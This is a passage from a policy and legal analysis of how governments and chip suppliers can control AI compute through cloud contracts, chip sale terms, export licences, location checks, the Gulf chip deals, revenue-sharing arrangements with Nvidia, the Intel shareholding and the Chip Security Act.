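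The government would also struggle to enforce the promise. If the provider failed to report a training run, the government could stop buying, but it would lose a service it needed. It could sue, but it would have trouble showing how much money it had lost from not hearing about someone else's model. In the United States, a president who imposed the rule through the Procurement Act might also lose in court on the same ground as the government did in *Liberty Mutual*.

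Customers can also leave. Suppose that, of ten developers training large models, two rent from this provider, five rent from its competitors and three own their chips. The rule covers two of the ten at first, and only one if one of them leaves. Moving might be expensive, because the developer would have to find a large block of available chips elsewhere and transfer its data. But Israel's defence ministry moved some of its work away from Microsoft within months, and a developer could wait until its contract ended before moving.

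A rule would cost each provider less if all of them accepted it. If the developers had no unregulated provider to move to, the chance of losing them might fall from 20 to 5 per cent, and the rule would cost this provider $20 million instead of $65 million. Few companies can host a frontier training run, so a government could plausibly negotiate with all of them. But each would want proof that its competitors had signed, and the last one to sign could win business by holding out. A statute avoids this problem by binding all the providers on the same day.

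A contract has an advantage over a statute when developers might move abroad, because it can require the provider to apply the rule at all its data centres, including those in other countries, if local law allows. A developer would then have to change providers, not just locations, to avoid the rule. Heim and colleagues thought a lasting system would need international agreement, because some countries may try to attract AI companies with weaker rules.

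Even if every provider signed, the rule would cover only seven of the ten developers in the example. The other three use their own data centres, so no compute provider could refuse them service, although they still had to buy their chips from a supplier. Heim and colleagues wanted regulators to treat a company's use of its own data centres like any other customer's use, so that large developers could not escape the rules by owning their chips. A cloud contract can do this only if the developer also sells cloud services to the government and agrees to report on its own training.

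## Governing AI compute through chip supply agreements

Even a developer with its own data centres has to buy chips. The seller can make it promise, before delivery, where the chips will go and who will use them, but the promise is hard to enforce once the chips have been paid for and delivered. In the deals that the United States has made or encouraged since 2024, the pressure on buyers to keep such promises has come mostly from export licences, which are issued under a statute, and from the buyers' need for future chips.

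### What a seller can require

| Term | How the seller can check | What it can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Chips stay at a named site | Visits, or signals from the chips | Refuse further orders and claim damages |
| Only permitted users | The buyer's customer records | The same, if the records are honest |
| No resale | Serial numbers on chips that turn up elsewhere | Sue the buyer, but usually not the new owner |
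| Inspection | Counting the chips on the day | Treat a refusal as a breach |
| Remote checks | Signed reports from the chips | Withhold software updates and support |

The ban on resale shows why these terms are weak on their own. If company A promises not to resell 1,000 chips and then sells them to company B, the seller can sue A but would struggle to prove damages, since A paid the full price. The seller cannot sue B for breach because B never signed the contract. American patent law does not help either, because the Supreme Court held in 2017, in a case about printer cartridges, that a company cannot use its patents to restrict a product's use or resale after selling it.

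The better deterrent is the loss of future supplies. Suppose a buyer could make $20 million by reselling its chips, but expects $100 million in profit from chips it hopes to buy later. It will keep its promise not to resell if it thinks the chance of getting caught and cut off is above 20 per cent. A shell company that a smuggler set up for one purchase has no future business to lose, so the seller has to identify it before shipping.

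Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, reportedly relies on this kind of pressure. The Financial Times reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had told cloud companies to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese customers. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026), sales staff gave the instruction orally, and it applied only to new contracts. Nvidia has not confirmed it. An unwritten rule would be hard to enforce in court, but cloud companies may follow it anyway to secure future chip supplies.

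On 30 November Nvidia announced that it will require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets them prove the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency. It already covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia gave no start date and did not say what would happen to companies that refused (Voltgrid News, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026). In Southeast Asia, Nvidia reportedly makes monitoring a condition of official partner status (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

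A trusted server can check a chip's location by measuring how long the chip takes to answer. Light in a fibre-optic cable travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond is at most 100 km away. The method is accurate to about 30 km at best, which is enough to tell Malaysia from Shanghai but not one data centre from its neighbour. Fleet Intelligence instead relies on signed reports from the chips, which only Nvidia's two latest generations support. Voltgrid News adds that an adversary with enough resources could make a chip appear to be somewhere else. Neither method shows who is using the chip.

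### Selling, leasing and renting access

Under a lease, the supplier still owns the chips. It can take them back if the customer breaks the terms, and anyone who buys them from the customer usually gets no better right to them than the customer had. But recovering chips from a warehouse abroad requires the help of local courts and police, and a smuggler can move the chips before they act. The supplier also has to finance the chips and bears the loss if newer chips make them obsolete.

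A supplier has more control when it rents out access to chips over the internet than when it ships them, because the chips never leave its building. Lennart Heim and Janet Egan argued to the Commerce Department in 2023 that a provider can cut off a cloud customer at any time but cannot take back a chip it has shipped. The Biden administration later planned to let companies such as Google and Microsoft offer AI services abroad without individual licences if they reported key information and blocked Chinese access (Alper and Freifeld, in *Major cloud providers could get key role in AI chip access*). The government issued the resulting regulation in January 2025 but never enforced it.

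James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes that chips stop working unless their owners keep obtaining new licences from a regulator, which would give sold chips some of the features of leased ones. Petrie thought a firmware update could add this to existing chips such as Nvidia's H100, though an attacker with the right equipment could defeat it. Nvidia opposes built-in kill switches and argued in August 2025 that hackers could exploit them.

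Renting out chips gives the provider control only if it wants to use it. Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips rented time on them in Southeast Asia, where imports rose sharply, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). For several years the export rules appeared to allow these rentals.

A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that gives companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)).

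A data centre that buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the limit needs a licence from BIS, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Exporters that ship without a licence must warn the buyer of this requirement. A flow-down clause would have a similar effect, but the rule also applies to later owners who signed nothing. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future exports, so even this rule relies partly on their need for more chips.

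The rule may be open to challenge. BIS had previously advised that the export regulations did not cover selling computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also asked Congress for a law extending its authority, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A court might ask why BIS wanted a new law if it already had the power. Nvidia says it will apply the rule worldwide, but it too wants Congress to authorise the rule.

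### Microsoft's promises about G42

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. American officials worried that G42 might pass technology to China, so the companies signed a binding security agreement, backed by assurances to the American and Emirati governments. G42 also agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations, according to The New York Times.

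Smith told Reuters the following month that Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London. Arbitration there avoids the Emirati courts and could let Microsoft pursue G42's assets in other countries, which makes the promise stronger than most resale bans. However, Microsoft is also G42's shareholder and supplier, so it might be slow to start a case that would lower the value of its own investment.

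The American government had a more direct power, because Microsoft needed export licences to ship advanced chips to the UAE. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had obtained licences for the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips under Joe Biden, and for the equivalent of another 60,400 that September under Donald Trump. Officials could influence the project by withholding the next licence, without having to win an arbitration.

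### The Gulf chip deals

In May 2025 the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for cooperation on AI and chips, but the agreement did not entitle the Emirati company G42 to any chips. Six months later the United States allowed G42 and Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

Those first approvals left the buyers dependent on Washington. According to Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*, Humain expects to need 400,000 chips over four years, so the 35,000 approved are less than 9 per cent of its plan. If it broke the conditions on the first batch, it would put the rest at risk.

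The UAE then obtained better terms. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), a rule issued in July 2026, kept the licence requirement for advanced chips going to the country but exempted its government and a list of approved companies, including G42, its affiliate Core42 and several American firms. G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies", which the rule does not define, by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their status. The political economist June Park told EnterpriseAM (*A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its*, 2026) that Abu Dhabi is more likely to hold on to the status than to restructure the companies for it.

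Saudi Arabia has only a licence, which the United States can revoke for a specific product or user. Park thinks the UAE's closer defence ties and its cooperation with an American export control officer stationed there help explain the difference. But the UAE's status is less secure than it looks, because BIS can change such rules without asking for public comments.

G42's exemption lets it buy the chips without a licence, but the July rule leaves in place separate licence requirements that depend on the use or the user. One of these is the November rule on remote access, under which G42 would need a licence to rent more than the permitted amount of computing power to a Chinese company.

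| Source of the promise | Example | Who enforces it | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private contract | G42's promises to Microsoft | Microsoft | Arbitration and financial penalties |
| Agreement between governments | The US–UAE framework of May 2025 | The two governments, through diplomacy | Slower or fewer approvals |
| Export licence or rule | G42's approved status | BIS and federal prosecutors | Loss of chips, fines and prison |

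The contract can cover details that a regulation leaves out, such as who may enter a building, and the framework can commit the other government to help with inspections. But both depend heavily on the licence, because wilful violations of American export law can bring up to 20 years in prison, a penalty no private seller can threaten.

### The government's share of Nvidia's China sales

In August 2025, at Trump's request, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China in return for export licences. Days later the White House said it was still working out the deal's legality and mechanics (Tom's Hardware's *White House confirms it's still figuring out the legality*).

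The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. Thea Kendler, a former senior export official, thought the legal authority was "murky" even if the payments were side deals outside the licensing process (Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025)). The government could argue that the companies volunteered to share revenue from later sales and paid nothing for the application itself. But Trump's own statements suggest that they would not have received the licences without paying, according to an analysis in Lawfare. *Tingey*, the 1831 case about the navy purser, supports this objection because the court refused to let an official use his position to extract terms that the statute did not allow.

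The second objection comes from the Constitution, which says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The government may charge exporters for a service, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1998 that a harbour charge based on the value of exported cargo was a tax. Fifteen per cent of revenue looks much more like that charge than like the cost of processing a licence. The government's best reply was that the chips came from factories in Taiwan and could go straight to China, so they might not count as exports from any American state.

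The companies had little reason to sue, since the deal reopened a large market for them. Lawfare suggests that others could sue, including competing chipmakers and American customers who had to wait longer for chips. In late August, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a regulation requiring the payments.

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers and that the government would receive 25 per cent. This time the administration relied on existing statutes. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that it combined a 25 per cent import tariff, under a law on trade and national security, with an export rule that sends the chips through the United States for testing. A chip made in Taiwan therefore incurs the tariff when it enters the United States, and a laboratory tests it before it goes to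 China.

The tariff avoids the ban on licence fees more convincingly than the August deal did, because the government collects it on import under a separate law. Part of the constitutional problem remains. Chips that stay in American data centres are exempt, so HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips* describes the tariff as in effect a levy on exports. Sending the chips through the United States also weakens the argument that they are not exports from an American state. A court that looked at the practical effect might still object, but the government can now cite a tariff statute instead of a private bargain.

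The export rule also sets conditions that do more for security than a payment does. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the number shipped to American customers. If Nvidia had supplied 200,000 H200s to American customers, it could ship at most 100,000 to China and Macau. The Chinese buyer must check its own customers, and the exporter must list remote users from China and several other countries.

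China's government had encouraged companies to use Chinese processors, and by July 2026 only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached the mainland and Hong Kong, according to the American official quoted in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under Chinese import licences in August. Nvidia has since stopped selling the chip there, so the United States has no new H200 sales to earn money from or attach conditions to.

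### Intel's subsidy becomes a shareholding

Also in August 2025, the government rewrote its agreement with Intel, the American chip manufacturer. Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, the Commerce Department had awarded Intel up to $7.9 billion for new factories, to be paid as Intel met project milestones, and had paid $2.2 billion of it. Under the new deal, the government used the remaining $5.7 billion, plus $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for the Pentagon, to buy 433.3 million Intel shares at $20.47 each, or 9.9 per cent of the company.

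The amended agreement removed the project milestones and Intel's obligation to share certain profits with the government. Intel also no longer faced repayment claims over the $2.2 billion. According to Reuters, Intel still may not use the money for dividends or share buybacks, make certain deals that would change control of the company, or expand in certain countries. The CHIPS Act requires the limits on buybacks, dividends and foreign expansion, so officials could not bargain those away.

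The shares give the government little control over Intel. It has no board seat and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also received a five-year right to buy up to 240.5 million more shares at $20 each if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51 per cent. If the share price were then $30, the government would gain about $2.4 billion at the other shareholders' expense. This right discourages a sale of the business, much as a change-of-control clause would.

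The deal lets taxpayers profit if Intel recovers, and it gave the struggling company cash sooner. But before August the government could have withheld up to $5.7 billion if Intel did not build the factories. Afterwards it owned shares that would lose value if Intel failed, and it had no right to order construction or decide who could buy Intel's chips. A president can still pressure Intel in other ways, but the shareholding adds little to that power.

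The CHIPS Act let the Commerce Department support chip factories but did not expressly mention buying shares in the companies it funded. Critics questioned whether the department had that authority, and Intel warned investors that the deal might lead to litigation. As with the China payments, the company itself was unlikely to sue, because it had agreed to the deal and received the money.

### Resale, other suppliers and chips already sold

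Smuggling is the most obvious way around a supply agreement. In 2026 prosecutors charged senior employees of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling about $2.5 billion of Nvidia-based servers into China. Bloomberg also found servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips at a data centre in Shanghai. The manufacturer, Gigabyte, confirmed that it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*.

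A location check might have revealed the Malaysian shipment sooner, but it would not have brought the servers back. It also works better against a careless buyer than against a smuggler who disconnects the chips from the internet. A missing signal could still prompt an inspection. That is useful if the seller stops supplying the customer until someone has counted the chips.

Honest customers bear some of the burden. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), an executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company that sells Nvidia servers in Malaysia, complained that customers who had already passed proper screening faced a new layer of compliance. But he said he would gladly install the tracking software if it helped customers get approval. This suggests that buyers will accept fairly intrusive checks when a licence depends on them.

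Strict terms may also push buyers towards other suppliers. If only Nvidia restricted its customers' business with China, they could switch to AMD, but an export rule covers both companies. Gulf buyers have few alternatives. EnterpriseAM reports that no rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training, and that AMD's and Qualcomm's chips need the same American approvals. American conditions are mainly meant to restrict China, but they have the least influence there because China has its own chipmakers and has banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres.

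An ordinary sale gives the seller no right to recover the chips, and this is the hardest problem to fix. If BIS revoked Humain's licence after 35,000 chips had arrived, it could stop further deliveries and restrict support, but the data centre could keep running. A contract could give the supplier the right to buy the chips back, but enforcing that right abroad would require the buyer's cooperation or a local court's help.

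Chip obsolescence helps the United States because a developer that replaces its chips has to return to the supplier and accept the terms then on offer. Iridium's new satellites, by contrast, took the company outside the government's old contract. Each new generation of chips renews the supplier's leverage as long as its chips are better than the alternatives. But a buyer that needs only one large delivery for a dangerous project is much harder to restrain.

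### Bills that would require location checks

Congress is close to putting some of these checks into law. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism on exported advanced AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee removed the last obstacle to including it in the annual defence bill by agreeing to add it, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both houses still had to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for more than half a century.

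The Chip Security Act is less strict than its supporters sometimes suggest. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's text lets the Commerce Department choose between location signals and periodic inspections. Rehman also objects that the inspections need not be unannounced, so a buyer could remove incriminating items before the inspectors arrived. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the committee's version did not require tracking technology or a remote off switch, and it let the department waive some duties to protect American competitiveness.

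The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a supporter of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that the company could do the tracking (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia's November announcement weakens the industry's objection, at least for Nvidia's newest chips.

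A second measure in the defence bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad, which could settle the doubts about BIS's authority over rented compute. A separate bill, which the Senate has passed, would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected in smuggling cases (*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*). The reward might lead employees to report some diverted shipments that a location signal would miss.
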